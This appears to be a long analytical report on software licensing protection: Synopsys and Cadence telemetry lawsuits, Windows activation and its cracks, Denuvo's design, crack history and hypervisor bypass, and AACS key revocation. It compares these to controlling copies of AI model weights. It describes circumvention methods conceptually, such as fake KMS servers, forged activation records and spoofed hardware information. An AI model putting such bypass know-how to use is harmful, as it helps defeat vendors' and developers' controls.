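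In its complaint against Ubiquiti, quoted on the security industry site IPVM, Synopsys said that its key codes control how many copies of its software a customer may run and for how long. It alleged that Ubiquiti had never had a valid license for the software in dispute and had used counterfeit keys that it either downloaded or made with downloaded tools. Midpage's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks* (2018), a summary of a ruling in the case, adds that the alleged use lasted about three years and also involved evaluation keys, which vendors give prospective customers for a trial.

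Synopsys found out through tracking tools built into the programs. Ubiquiti and a subsidiary responded with claims of their own, calling the tools spyware and accusing Synopsys and its anti-piracy contractor of secretly collecting confidential data and passing it to third parties, in breach of a nondisclosure agreement. Some of the evidence was abroad, and an order in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* held that computers in Taiwan were not automatically exempt from discovery, the process by which each side must hand over evidence.

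In June 2018 the judge let Synopsys add new racketeering allegations after finding enough evidence that Ubiquiti may have willfully ignored its employees' misconduct. Law360's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* lists no later developments, including any trial or final judgment. The ruling did not decide whether Synopsys's claims were true, so the account of forged keys remains an allegation.

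### Usage telemetry

Synopsys used a form of usage telemetry, in which the program reports to its vendor where and how it is running. A report may identify the computer, its network and the license in use. The vendor compares the reports with its sales records, works out which organizations are using unlicensed copies, and demands payment or sues.

Telemetry can survive a crack because it has no visible effect. A cracker can tell that the license check is gone because the program opens, but nothing shows that a reporting function is still running. Someone who only wants a working program may never look for it.

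Cadence, a competitor of Synopsys, has sued Yunjing, a Chinese group that makes robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the allegation that Yunjing's companies used cracked versions of Cadence's software from a website outside the United States. A "phone home" feature recorded more than 200,000 unauthorized uses.

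That number shows how much telemetry can reveal, but if the allegation is true, cracked copies kept working while Cadence collected the data. Telemetry gives the vendor evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on whether a court has jurisdiction over the user. The order in *Cadence v. Yunjing* (2026) records that the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case partly on the ground that it had no jurisdiction over them. Users in the vendor's own country are easier to sue. Synopsys' *Complaint for Violation of Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2021) accused the University of Rhode Island of circumventing its license system, and asked for damages and an order to stop.

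A user can also defeat telemetry by running the program on a computer with no outside connection or by blocking its messages. Vendors therefore catch careless users more often than careful ones. Telemetry for an AI model would have the same weakness as a license check, because a customer with a plain copy of the weights could run the model with software that sends no reports.

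## Product activation in mass-market software

Lawsuits do little to stop a family that buys one copy of Windows from installing it on three computers. Microsoft calls this casual copying. When it introduced activation in Office XP and Windows XP in 2001, it estimated that casual copying made up as much as half of all software piracy. Microsoft has rebuilt the activation system several times since, and attackers have broken some part of every version.

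### How Windows XP activation worked

A customer who bought Windows XP in a shop went through this sequence:

1. The customer typed in the product key, a 25-character code unique to that boxed copy. Windows derived a product ID from it.
2. Windows read ten facts about the hardware, such as the graphics card, the amount of memory and the network adapter's address, and condensed them into an eight-byte hardware hash.
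3. Windows sent the product ID and the hash to Microsoft. A customer with no connection could read them out over the phone as a 50-digit number.
4. Microsoft's server checked the request and returned a digitally signed certificate. Over the phone, the customer received a 42-digit code instead.
5. Windows stored the result. At each login it compared the current hardware with the hardware present at activation.

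Microsoft made the hash coarse to protect privacy. Windows keeps only six bits derived from the processor's serial number, for example, and nobody can work back from six bits to the serial number. Six bits allow 64 values, so if manufacturers sell 100 million PCs in a year, about 1.6 million of them will share each value.

Customers also replace parts, so the check has to allow some changes. On an ordinary desktop PC with the same network adapter, Windows required a new activation only after six of the other values had changed, or four without that adapter. In Microsoft's own example, a user replaces the motherboard, processor, graphics card and CD drive, doubles the memory and adds a second disk, and Windows still does not require a new activation. Microsoft's server also automatically approved up to four activations a year on substantially different hardware.

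Customers had 30 days to activate Windows XP. After that, Windows blocked ordinary logins but kept running background services, as Maffeo explained in *Deploying Windows XP Using Windows Product Activation* (2001).

### Copies that never contacted Microsoft

Most buyers never saw the activation process. Microsoft expected PC makers to activate more than 80 percent of new machines in the factory. Many PC makers did this by placing a marker in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer. Windows checked for the marker at startup and, if it was there, required no activation with Microsoft.

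Large organizations were exempt too, because their administrators set up thousands of PCs automatically, often by copying one prepared disk, and could not practically activate each machine by hand. Microsoft gave them volume copies that required no activation or hardware check, only a product key that worked on any number of computers.

Attackers did find ways around the activation process. Redmond Magazine's *Inside Activation* reported in August 2001, two months before Windows XP went on sale, that a German company had found it could be thwarted. But most pirates did not need to bypass activation. According to Microsoft's *Volume Activation 2.0 Overview Guide*, leaked volume keys accounted for over 80 percent of Windows XP piracy, and these keys worked immediately because volume copies did not require activation.

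*Technical Details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP* (Schulman, 2002) reproduces the bulletin in which Microsoft described its response. Most pirated installations used one of two volume keys that no customer had deployed, so Microsoft could block both without affecting anyone who had paid. Service Pack 1, a large update released about ten months after launch, would not install on copies with those keys. It also repaired copies in which a crack had disabled activation, so that they required activation. Windows Update, the online update service, began checking keys against a list of about a billion valid ones.

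But a pirate who did without updates kept a working copy.

### Vista's activation servers

Windows Vista, launched for businesses on November 30, 2006, ended volume customers' exemption from activation. *New Anti-Piracy Tools Will Delay Enterprise Adoption of Vista* (Galli, 2006) reported that analysts expected the new rules to hold back corporate adoption in 2007. Organizations could either activate each PC once with Microsoft or run their own activation server, called a Key Management Service (KMS) server. A KMS server would activate Vista only after at least 25 physical computers had contacted it, a threshold that companies could easily reach but households could not.

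Eight days after Vista's launch, *Pirates Spoof Vista's Enterprise Activation* (Keizer, 2006) reported that pirates were circulating an imitation Key Management Service (KMS) server. It could both grant and renew activations, so their 180-day limit was no obstacle. KMS was vulnerable because it served PCs that could not contact Microsoft and so had to trust another machine to activate them.

Pirates had also posted cracked copies of Vista before the launch, some made by mixing files from the test and final versions. BetaNews' *Microsoft Fights Back Against Vista Pirates* (2006) describes an update, released two weeks after the launch, that detected these mixed copies. Users had 30 days to activate properly before Windows entered reduced functionality mode, which suspended some features.

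By April 2007 attackers were imitating the PC makers' BIOS markers as well. In December, Microsoft (2007) announced that Vista's first service pack would disable this method and another one, which extended the 30-day grace period, in some cases to 2099. By then the BIOS method had worked for at least eight months.

### Windows 7

OSnews (2009) reported that attackers had cracked Windows 7 almost three months before its release on October 22, 2009. Gizmodo's *Windows 7 RTM Cracked* reported that the crack came only six days after the final version leaked. The attackers combined a leaked product key, meant for Lenovo's PCs, with an imitation of the BIOS marker.

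BetaNews' *Cat-and-mouse game begins* (2009) reported that Microsoft moved to block the key within days. Lenovo had not yet sold any PCs with it, so the two companies could keep buyers from being affected. A year later, the key would have been on many legitimate machines and much harder to block. Even so, the crack activated Windows offline, and OSnews expected Microsoft to have trouble disabling it.

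In February 2010 Microsoft released an update that detected more than 70 activation exploits and replaced altered files with good ones. Much like antivirus software, the update contacted Microsoft every 90 days to check for further exploits (Thurrott, 2010, *Windows Activation Technologies Update for Windows 7*). If the PC was offline on the ninetieth day, the update waited another 90 days. Installing it was optional, and users could remove it.

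### TSforge and the move to hardware

Until 2025, public attacks on Windows activation mostly worked around its core, the encrypted record in which Windows stores its activation status. TSforge, which a hacker group released in February 2025, forges that record. It can activate every edition of Windows since Windows 7 and Office since 2013, according to Android Authority (2025). The group had announced in November 2024 that it had broken almost all of Microsoft's licensing protection (gHacks' *Hackers claim to have cracked Microsoft's software licensing protection almost entirely* (2024)). Fintter's *TSforge a new tool exploits all versions of Windows activation* (2025) calls TSforge the first successful direct attack on the core since Vista introduced it.

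If that is right, the core held for more than 18 years. But this is weak evidence of its strength, because pirates had easier routes throughout. Microsoft's 2007 blog post *Reported OEM BIOS Hacks* made a similar point about Windows XP, whose BIOS markers had drawn little attention because there were simpler ways to pirate it.

A Windows update in November 2025 disabled a different bypass, which had extended the 180-day volume activation period to 2038. Microsoft did not mention the change in its release notes. Two other methods, including TSforge, still worked afterwards, according to Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* (2025).

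In July 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that attackers had exploited fake and cloned Key Management Service (KMS) servers, and announced a hardware check for KMS servers. The server must contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can prove a machine's identity, and Microsoft must verify that proof before the server can activate anything. From August 2026, Windows Server 2025 was due to show notices on whether a machine qualifies. The check becomes mandatory only with the next long-term release of Windows Server, and Notebookcheck pointed out that nothing had changed yet.

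The plan addresses a weakness that pirates first exploited almost 20 years earlier. According to TechSpot, it might end piracy through fake KMS servers, but TSforge can reportedly bypass the whole activation system. Microsoft has also moved its own licensing servers to confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the processor works on it (Neowin's *Microsoft moves Windows licensing to Azure confidential computing, enhancing security*). This protects Microsoft's keys from theft, but a PC with a forged activation record doesn't need to contact those servers.

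Customers without an internet connection can no longer activate Windows by phone, one of their original options. An online portal has replaced it, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Kills Offline Phone-Based Windows Activation, Moves Fully Online Now*.

### Adobe's subscriptions

In 2013 Adobe began offering new versions of Photoshop and its other design programs only through a subscription, Creative Cloud. The complete programs were still stored and run on the customer's computer, and they checked the subscription online from time to time. News sites reported a working crack of the new Photoshop about a day after its release that June.

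Generative Fill, which Adobe added to Photoshop in 2023, creates parts of an image with an AI model that runs on Adobe's servers, so cracking Photoshop does not give a pirate the model. The pirate still needs someone's account, which Adobe can close, or a substitute model.

### When revocation hit paying customers

Microsoft used a program called Windows Genuine Advantage to periodically recheck, or validate, copies of Windows already in use. On August 24, 2007, the program's servers began rejecting genuine copies. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that staff had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers. Engineers restored activation in under 30 minutes and assumed they had fixed validation too, but they lacked the monitoring to notice that it was still failing.

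The fault lasted just under 20 hours and affected fewer than 12,000 systems, according to Microsoft's *Update on validation issues*. Affected customers could still use their PCs, but they saw a message that their copy was not genuine and lost the Aero visual effects, optional updates, part of the built-in malware protection and a feature that speeds up the computer. Microsoft said none of them entered reduced functionality mode. A software developer in Germany wrote on Microsoft's blog that they had accused their son and their daughter's friend of stealing the product key, then spent two hours on the phone and online. According to The Register (2007), a similar failure had occurred the year before.

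To allow for server outages, Microsoft had made validation pass by default when a PC got no response. This did not help in August because the servers were running but returned the wrong result. The default also lets a pirate pass validation by blocking the connection. Microsoft 365 programs instead lose functions after about 30 days without contact with the servers, which puts paying customers at greater risk from a long outage.

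In December 2007 Microsoft announced that it would drop reduced functionality mode, its strongest penalty, about a year after introducing it. The company cited feedback from customers and partners. A Microsoft manager denied any connection with the validation failures, according to CRN's *Microsoft Axes Vista Reduced Functionality Mode*. Unlicensed copies of Vista would keep all their features but show a black desktop background and repeated reminders. The 2010 update for Windows 7 was similarly cautious, looking only for traces of known exploits to avoid accusing paying customers.

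### Why Microsoft tolerated leaks

Microsoft chose to tolerate some of the leakage. In the 2007 post on BIOS hacks, it said it gave priority to methods that organized counterfeiters could sell at scale, because these deceived buyers who thought they were getting a genuine copy. It wasn't trying to stop every "mad scientist" who wanted to hack Windows. Microsoft's *Windows 7 OEM Product Key Leak* (2009) repeated the point. Bill Gates had been blunter in 1998, when he told students at the University of Washington that if people in China were going to steal software, Microsoft wanted them to steal Microsoft's, and would work out how to collect later.

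Microsoft could tolerate this because PC makers paid for Windows on most new computers, and large companies bought it under contract. Activation mainly had to stop ordinary buyers from pirating Windows, and it may have done so. In late 2007 Microsoft put Vista's piracy rate at less than half that of Windows XP, and attributed about five percent of the growth in its revenue from PC makers to falling piracy. But it based the piracy comparison partly on failed validations, so a crack that passed validation would have made the rate look lower.

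Microsoft was not entirely free to make activation stricter, because doing so would have inconvenienced paying customers. In 2002, for example, it left its volume key format unchanged so that keys it had already issued would keep working. An AI developer would face the same pressure from companies that want models to run offline and without interruption. But a developer withdrawing a dangerous model may need to stop every copy, while Microsoft could accept millions of unlicensed copies as long as enough people paid.

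## Game protection and the time it took to crack Denuvo

Microsoft could wait years for people to start paying for Windows, but publishers of big-budget games earn most of their money around the release date, so a crack on the first day costs them far more than one a year later. Game crackers compete to be first, so time to crack is much better documented for games than for professional software.

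### Disc checks, StarForce and Ubisoft's servers

Many PC games of the 1990s and 2000s ran only with the original disc in the drive. Later versions of SecuROM, a system that a Sony subsidiary introduced in 1998, measured the physical position of data on the disc, which ordinary copying does not reproduce. But the check still produced only a yes or no, so crackers could remove it.

Grimshaw (2010), in *How many days is a PC Game Pirate free?*, found that crackers had broken the copy protection on 63 percent of games by the release date, 84 percent by the next day and 92 percent by the day after that. Grimshaw acknowledged that the dataset was small but did not say how many games it covered. Grimshaw's own company took a different approach to protection, so it had some interest in making existing systems look weak.

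Only five games on Grimshaw's list lasted ten days or more. Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory, which used a Russian system called StarForce 3, went uncracked for 422 days, from March 2005 until May 2006. The others lasted 55, 34, 26 and 10 days. All five used protection that was new at the time, and Grimshaw concluded that each system weakens as crackers get more practice with it. That is plausible, but two of the games, BioShock and Alone in the Dark, used the same new version of SecuROM, and Alone in the Dark lasted longer even though it came out later.

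In 2010, Ubisoft introduced a system that required players to be online whenever they played or saved their progress, even in single-player games (Martin, 2010, *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable*). The first two games to use it in Europe, Assassin's Creed 2 and Silent Hunter 5, came out in early March, and the servers failed within days. The Escapist's *Ubisoft Blames DRM Outage on "Server Attack"* reported that the outage lasted more than ten hours. Ubisoft blamed an attack and said that the outage lasted six and a half hours and that 95 percent of players had noticed nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ubisoft's Internet DRM Servers Are Under Attack*.

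Pirate sites had announced cracks almost immediately, but these were incomplete. According to Slashdot's *Ubisoft's DRM Cracked*, players could start Assassin's Creed 2 but not get past a certain point in the story, which suggests the game relied on the server for more than permission to start. A crack that removed the system entirely was circulating by late April, about seven weeks after release. Grimshaw gives 34 days for The Settlers 7, another game with the same system. Grimshaw also writes that crackers broke the system within 24 hours, but that figure probably counts the incomplete cracks.

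### How Denuvo works

Denuvo is an Austrian company whose main product, an anti-tamper system, has the same name. Its founders bought out the part of Sony's disc business that had developed SecuROM. The football game FIFA 15, released in September 2014, was the first to use the system. Denuvo had 45 employees when Irdeto, a larger security firm, acquired it in January 2018.

A publisher's own license check, or that of an online store such as Steam, decides whether the customer may play. Denuvo protects that check and ties the game to one machine:

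1. When the customer first starts the game, it collects facts about the computer's hardware and software and sends them to Denuvo's server.
2. The server returns a ticket, a block of data made for that game on that machine.
3. The game stores the ticket and can then run without a connection.
4. During play, protected parts of the game read the machine's characteristics again and combine them with the ticket. On the right machine, this yields values that the game needs. On another machine it yields wrong values, and the game fails.

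Outlook Respawn describes the first exchange as a single contact that produces a token from the machine's components. Changing the processor or installing a major system update can require a new ticket. Denuvo limits each license to five devices in 24 hours.

The fourth step separates Denuvo from a simple disc check. Many small calculations in the game depend on the ticket, so a cracker cannot defeat Denuvo by changing the result of a single check. In principle, a cracker can buy the game, observe it running and replace each calculation that depends on the machine with its correct result, but Denuvo's other defenses make that slow.

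One of these is a private virtual machine. A processor normally runs instructions from a published set that any skilled analyst can read. Denuvo translates selected parts of the game into a different instruction set that no processor can run directly, and adds an interpreter to run it. If the original code subtracts ten from a character's health, the translated version may take hundreds of steps to do the same thing. The analyst has to work out what the interpreter does before they can understand the translated code. Running the interpreter also takes computing time, which is one reason customers complain that Denuvo slows games down, though the company denies that it does.

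Security researcher Maurice Heumann published a study of Denuvo in Hogwarts Legacy, a 2023 game. He found about 2,000 places in the code that depended on the identity of the machine, and he had to deal with all of them to run the game on a second computer. The analysis took several months. If a cracker misses even a handful of these places, the game can start normally and then crash ten hours later.

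### From 2014 to 2025

The table gives the usual time to a crack or bypass in each period, with examples. The pattern up to 2025 mostly follows Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*.

| Period | Usual time to crack | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month | Dragon Age: Inquisition, about 2 weeks; Lords of the Fallen, 272 days |
| 2015–16 | Months, with many games unbroken | Rise of the Tomb Raider, 193 days; Doom, nearly 4 months; Inside, 6 weeks |
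| 2017 | Days, then hours by October | Prey, 8 days; Resident Evil 7, 5 days; FIFA 18, release day |
| 2018 | Weeks to months, with exceptions | Shadow of the Tomb Raider, 64 days; FIFA 19, 63 days; Hitman 2, before release |
| Early 2019 | Less than two weeks | Ace Combat 7, 13 days; Resident Evil 2, 6 days; Metro Exodus, 4 days |
| 2020–25 | Most games unbroken | About 7 of 30 games from 2021 broken |
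| 2026 | Hours for many new games | Resident Evil Requiem, release day; Pragmata, before release |

3DM, a Chinese group, was the first to break Denuvo, in December 2014. Denuvo then upgraded its product, and in January 2016 3DM's founder nearly gave up on cracking Just Cause 3 and predicted that within a few years there would be no free games to play. Tom's Hardware says the upgraded version went uncracked for about a year and a half, which is a little generous. MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy* dates the crack of Rise of the Tomb Raider to August 2016, 193 days after release, and crackers broke Inside after six weeks. GamesIndustry.biz later wrote that Tomb Raider did not last three weeks, but two other outlets give 193 days.

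Crackers broke Denuvo faster in 2017. Kotaku reported that a group called CONSPIR4CY broke Resident Evil 7 in five days, and that one person, Baldman, cracked Prey in eight days and later cracked Nier: Automata and Tekken 7. By October, crackers were breaking big releases such as Middle-earth: Shadow of War and FIFA 18 on the day they came out. Schneier (2017), in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, still said Denuvo was probably the best protection for computer games.

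In the middle of that year, the company's chief executive, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, gave rare overall figures in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Denuvo*. He said more than 40 percent of the games Denuvo had protected since November 2016 were still uncracked. The rest had lasted more than 50 days on average, with times ranging from five days for Rime to more than 100 for others.

Neither number gives a typical time to crack. Some of the unbroken games had probably been on sale for only a few weeks, which makes Denuvo look more effective than it was. The 50-day average leaves out all the games that had not been cracked. A survival estimate would need each game's release date, which Blaukovitsch did not give.

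Denuvo improved again after its poor results in autumn 2017. Assassin's Creed Origins, which wrapped Denuvo in another anti-tamper product and added Ubisoft's own DRM, held for about three months. PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019) reports that its successor, Assassin's Creed Odyssey, held for 36 days. But by May 2019, PC Gamer listed six games that crackers had broken, out of about a dozen released with Denuvo that year, all within 13 days.

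Crackers didn't have to break Denuvo in two of the six games, Rage 2 and Devil May Cry 5, because they could use an unprotected copy of the program instead. Bethesda, which published Rage 2, had put Denuvo in the version it sold on Steam but left it out of the version in its own store. The other four games lasted 4, 6, 6 and 13 days. Each publisher mistake left a game with no effective protection, though including both games lowers the median only from six days to five.

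### Two crackers

Tom's Hardware calls 2020 to 2025 perhaps the driest period for pirates. The vast majority of protected games remained uncracked, and the rest were usually cracked long after release. Apparently only two people were actively cracking Denuvo in those years, first an anonymous cracker called Empress and then another who uses the name voices38.

Only informal counts exist of how many Denuvo games crackers failed to break. In one, they cracked seven of about 30 games in 2021 and only one in 2022. Another lists 20 uncracked games from 2021 and 25 from 2022, but omits games whose publishers later removed Denuvo. On either count, crackers broke well under half of the games from 2021 and almost none from 2022.

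With so few people cracking Denuvo, even modest protection could produce this record. A single cracker who needed six weeks per game would break about eight a year. Publishers released at least 37 games with Denuvo in 2023, so at least 29 would remain unbroken. Most of those would never have been attacked, though the cracker could have broken any one of them in six weeks.

Cracking Denuvo took rare technical skill, a lot of patience and enough free time, and it usually paid little. For a while, Denuvo's prospects depended largely on whether one or two people chose to do this work. One of them, Empress, took donations and concentrated on very popular games. In late 2025, Empress announced that they were retiring from cracking Denuvo, citing health problems and disillusionment with the piracy scene.

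Popularity may matter less than this suggests. A study by the researcher William Volckmann, described in heise online's *Games*, found that crackers did not break more expensive or better-reviewed games any faster than others. But neither price nor reviews directly measure how many people want a free copy, so demand may still have affected the crackers' choices.

Publishers also remove Denuvo themselves, and when they do so before anyone has cracked the game, nobody can tell how much longer the protection would have held. According to DSOGaming's *Denuvo explains why its anti-tamper tech was removed from DOOM*, Denuvo said publishers were free to remove it once it had served its purpose. Other publishers removed it because of cracks, complaints from players or the continuing charges that some contracts reportedly include.

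Some reported crack dates are also wrong. In June 2026 DSOGaming reported that voices38 had cracked Hogwarts Legacy and that this had taken more than three years. But Empress had already cracked an earlier version in 2023, within weeks of the game's release, so by the usual measure it is one of Denuvo's quicker failures.

### The hypervisor bypass

Blaukovitsch said in 2017 that every attack on Denuvo worked for only one game at a time. This remained largely true until December 2025, when a group called MKDev demonstrated a more general method on Persona 5 Royal and published an explanation of it.

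The method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls the hardware information the operating system receives. The pirates' hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's requests for information about the processor and returns false answers, so the game runs as it would on a licensed machine. This is a bypass rather than a crack, because Denuvo's checks and private virtual machine still run, but with false information.

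Removing the checks had taken months of work on each game because Denuvo had scattered and disguised them. The bypass avoided most of that work by falsifying the description of the machine that every protected game relied on. In the terms of Biddle and colleagues' darknet paper, Denuvo had been a fairly strong system for eleven years and became a weak one within a few months, without any change to the games.

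The users paid for this convenience with their own security. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) quotes Irdeto's warning that they had to disable several Windows defenses:

- Virtualization-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of the system.
- Memory integrity, which keeps unapproved code out of the core of Windows.
- Driver signature enforcement, which blocks drivers that lack a trusted signature.

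The first versions also required users to turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer. Users then had to install a hypervisor made by anonymous pirates and give it full control of the computer. A flaw in the hypervisor could give an intruder the same control, almost undetectably. The hypervisor also ran less reliably on Intel processors than on AMD ones.

One of the best-known distributors of pirated games at first refused to carry the bypasses, saying no game was worth the potential damage. It relented when a later version no longer required users to turn off Secure Boot. By the end of March 2026, TorrentFreak knew of no major security incident linked to the bypasses.

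Borderlands 4 was the first notable game to have its Denuvo protection bypassed. Resident Evil Requiem followed on its release day, after about an hour according to Tom's Hardware, and pirates were sharing Crimson Desert on the day it launched. Pragmata was bypassed before it went on sale. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* dates the bypass to two days before launch, while DSOGaming reported it the day before.

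The bypass also worked on games that had gone uncracked for years. Flores, in *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games*, reported that the number of games still protected had fallen from 52 to zero in about a month. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* slightly overstates this, because the pirates' count included bypasses as well as cracks, and many of the games had only been bypassed. PCGamesN more precisely excludes games for virtual reality headsets from the claim. The claim came from the piracy community, but the two outlets treated it as credible, and Irdeto had already acknowledged that bypasses affected its customers' games.

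This sudden collapse is a problem for anyone predicting how long a lock will last from its record. In November 2025, a survival analysis would have suggested that a Denuvo game that had survived its first year would probably last several more. By the end of April 2026, games released in 2021 and games released that week had lost their protection together. Their ages hardly mattered because they all shared the same weakness. For the same reason, data on 100 products with the same lock is closer to one observation than to 100 independent ones.

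### Countermeasures and 14-day checks

Irdeto said at the end of March that it was already preparing updated versions of the affected games. It promised that the updates would not slow the games down and that Denuvo would not run beneath Windows to counter the bypass. One of the people behind the bypasses argued that Denuvo could never reliably detect them from inside Windows. TorrentFreak mentions possible ways to detect a foreign hypervisor, such as measuring how quickly the processor responds.

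The early results were modest. TechSpot reported that the protection on Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection seemed somewhat harder to bypass than that on other games, taking pirates a few days instead of hours. In July they bypassed the protection on a new version of Assassin's Creed Black Flag. That month programmers also released a bypass method for Linux that, on recent processors, mostly did without a hypervisor and reportedly worked with 173 games.

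Denuvo and the publisher 2K Games reportedly went further by adding a mandatory online check every 14 days to several titles, including NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns. Previously, a paying customer's ticket stayed valid until their hardware or software changed. Now the game must regularly send a request to Denuvo's server and receive an answer. Tom's Hardware wrote that the bypass cannot imitate this exchange in practice. A pirate therefore needs a conventional crack that removes the code for the check.

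This makes Denuvo similar to revocation, because an uncracked copy stops working within two weeks if the server refuses its next request. As with Microsoft's periodic checks, paying customers can lose access when they are offline or the servers fail. In November 2021 several games with Denuvo became unplayable, reportedly because the company had let an internet domain expire. Regular checks would make customers more dependent on the company maintaining its domains and servers.

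### The return of conventional cracks

voices38 was getting faster at conventional cracking, so the new checks offered less protection than they would have at the slow pace of 2022. KitGuru's *Pirates begin to crack major Denuvo-protected 2025 games* reported the crack of Doom: The Dark Ages as the first for any Denuvo game from 2025. Resident Evil Requiem, which until then had only had a bypass, was cracked about a month later. On May 22, 2026, voices38 cracked Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight on its launch day, the first time anyone had done that to a Denuvo game by conventional means since Hitman 2 in 2018.

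These cracks change the game's own files and work with Windows security switched on, so many pirates preferred them. They do not always remove Denuvo completely. DSOGaming noted that the Hogwarts Legacy crack left much of Denuvo in place and worked around it. That crack came 14 days after the previous one, for 007 First Light.

In early September voices38 released cracks for five Denuvo games at once, including Star Wars Outlaws, Mortal Kombat 1 and Metal Gear Solid V, which dates from 2015. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, noted that the release followed a 21-day pause and judged that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. If voices38 did all the work during the pause, each game took about four days on average, but the work may have begun much earlier. Notebookcheck reported that another cracker returned at about the same time with a crack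 for Far Cry 5.

So the number of known conventional crackers may have risen from one to two. That sounds trivial, but it would double the workforce.

### Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38

Later that month Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California. As far as the news site TorrentFreak knew, Denuvo had never sued a cracker in the United States. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, lists the 26 games in the complaint. Electronic Arts has seven of them, more than any other publisher. Nineteen of the 26 games came out on PC from 2018 to 2024, and the other seven in 2025 or 2026.

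Denuvo sued under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It could not sue for copyright infringement because it does not own the copyright in any of these games. The Act lets anyone harmed by a violation sue, and Denuvo argued that the cracks damaged its business. It asked for damages and for a court order that would also cover games not yet made.

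The lawsuit's first visible effect was on a group it had not named. On September 28, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the bypass group had shut down after a member raised concerns about legal action. The threat of litigation may therefore have removed more crackers in a few weeks than years of technical work had. But MKDev had already published the method, so others could continue the work.

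Denuvo knew the cracker only by the pseudonym voices38. It had found a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles that it believed belonged to voices38, and it sought information about them from the three companies. On October 8, the judge objected to the 46 requests in Denuvo's first draft, partly because they intruded on privacy. Denuvo cut the list to nine, dropping its requests for payment records and login histories, and the judge approved the nine on October 16 (Frank, 2026, *Denuvo gegen Voices38*).

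None of the nine produced a name. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, described the answers:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Discord | A record for a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or IP address |
| Reddit | Eleven legal objections and no data |
| Valve, which runs Steam | Records for all seven accounts, with seven email addresses, different billing names and signs of use in several countries |

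Someone had deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the judge approved the requests. Denuvo took this as a sign that voices38 was following the case. Many of that account's logins came from addresses that Valve associates with Germany, but those addresses may belong to a service that hides the user's location.

In late November Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days, which would extend the deadline to March 15, 2027 (Sobiraj, 2026, *Denuvo versus voices38*). The company planned to pursue the email and internet providers and was examining the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with new releases. Some of this would require legal action abroad.

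The cracker voices38 wrote that everything would continue as normal. Cracks did continue, with Atomfall and two Demon Slayer games in October and Phantom Blade Zero in November.

Even a judgment against an unidentified person could help Denuvo remove accounts and download links, but it would not disable the cracked copies people already have.

### Failure or success

Denuvo's critics can cite 2026, when its protection sometimes failed before a new game went on sale. Paying players still had to accept online activation, possible slowdowns and, in some cases, checks every two weeks. Pirates got the game free, and those with a conventional crack also avoided the online checks.

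Denuvo says in its defense that it never promised more than a delay. Its marketing director told MCV as early as 2016 that the aim was to prevent early cracks. When crackers broke Doom after nearly four months, the company called the delay impressive for such a prominent game. Tom's Hardware agrees that, until the bypass appeared, Denuvo had worked as intended more often than not.

That defense depends on how long the "initial sales window" lasts. Kotaku asked Denuvo this in 2017, after crackers had broken several games within days, but had no answer by publication. A year later the company was emphasizing the first 14 days, and TorrentFreak (2018) suggested that this was the period it felt confident about. Because Denuvo chose that standard after a run of quick cracks, it is easier to meet than one set beforehand.

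Even so, 14 days is a useful test. Denuvo passed it for Tomb Raider, Doom and Inside in 2016, for several large games in 2018, and for nearly everything released between 2020 and 2025. It failed for many prominent games in 2017, for all six games PC Gamer listed as broken in early 2019, and for major releases in the spring of 2026. According to heise online, a crack makes practically no difference to revenue after 12 weeks. By that standard, most of the 2018 successes become failures, but the long periods of protection between 2020 and 2025 still count as successes.

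On balance, the case for Denuvo is convincing for publishers. A company that released a game in 2021 and saw no crack until 2026 got far more protection than it had paid for, and it lost little revenue to the bypass because it had already made most of its sales.

An AI developer who shipped weights in 2021 and wanted to withdraw them in 2026 would have benefited much less, because the protection would have held for five years and then failed just when the developer needed it. The inconvenience that limited the bypass would also help the developer less. Every player who uses the bypass has to weaken their own computer's security, which many reasonably refuse to do, while someone trying to extract weights might need to do this only once, on one machine.

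## Systems that could revoke keys: discs, pay television, consoles and graphics cards

Denuvo could not withdraw a crack, though it could strengthen its next release. The companies behind film discs, pay television and game consoles expected attackers to break some devices, so they built in ways to shut those devices out. Revocation mostly protected later discs, broadcasts and online services, and rarely took back anything customers already had.

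### How AACS excludes a player

AACS, the Advanced Access Content System, encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and HD DVD, a rival format that lost to Blu-ray in 2008. The earlier system for DVDs had no way to revoke keys, and attackers had broken it completely by 1999. Many disc players have no internet connection, so AACS delivers its revocations on the discs themselves.

The studio encrypts each film with a title key, and a media key unlocks the title key. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains encrypted copies of the media key. A player decrypts one of these copies with device keys installed at the factory. *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the licensing body AACS LA, explains how a new block can work for every player except those AACS LA wants to exclude.

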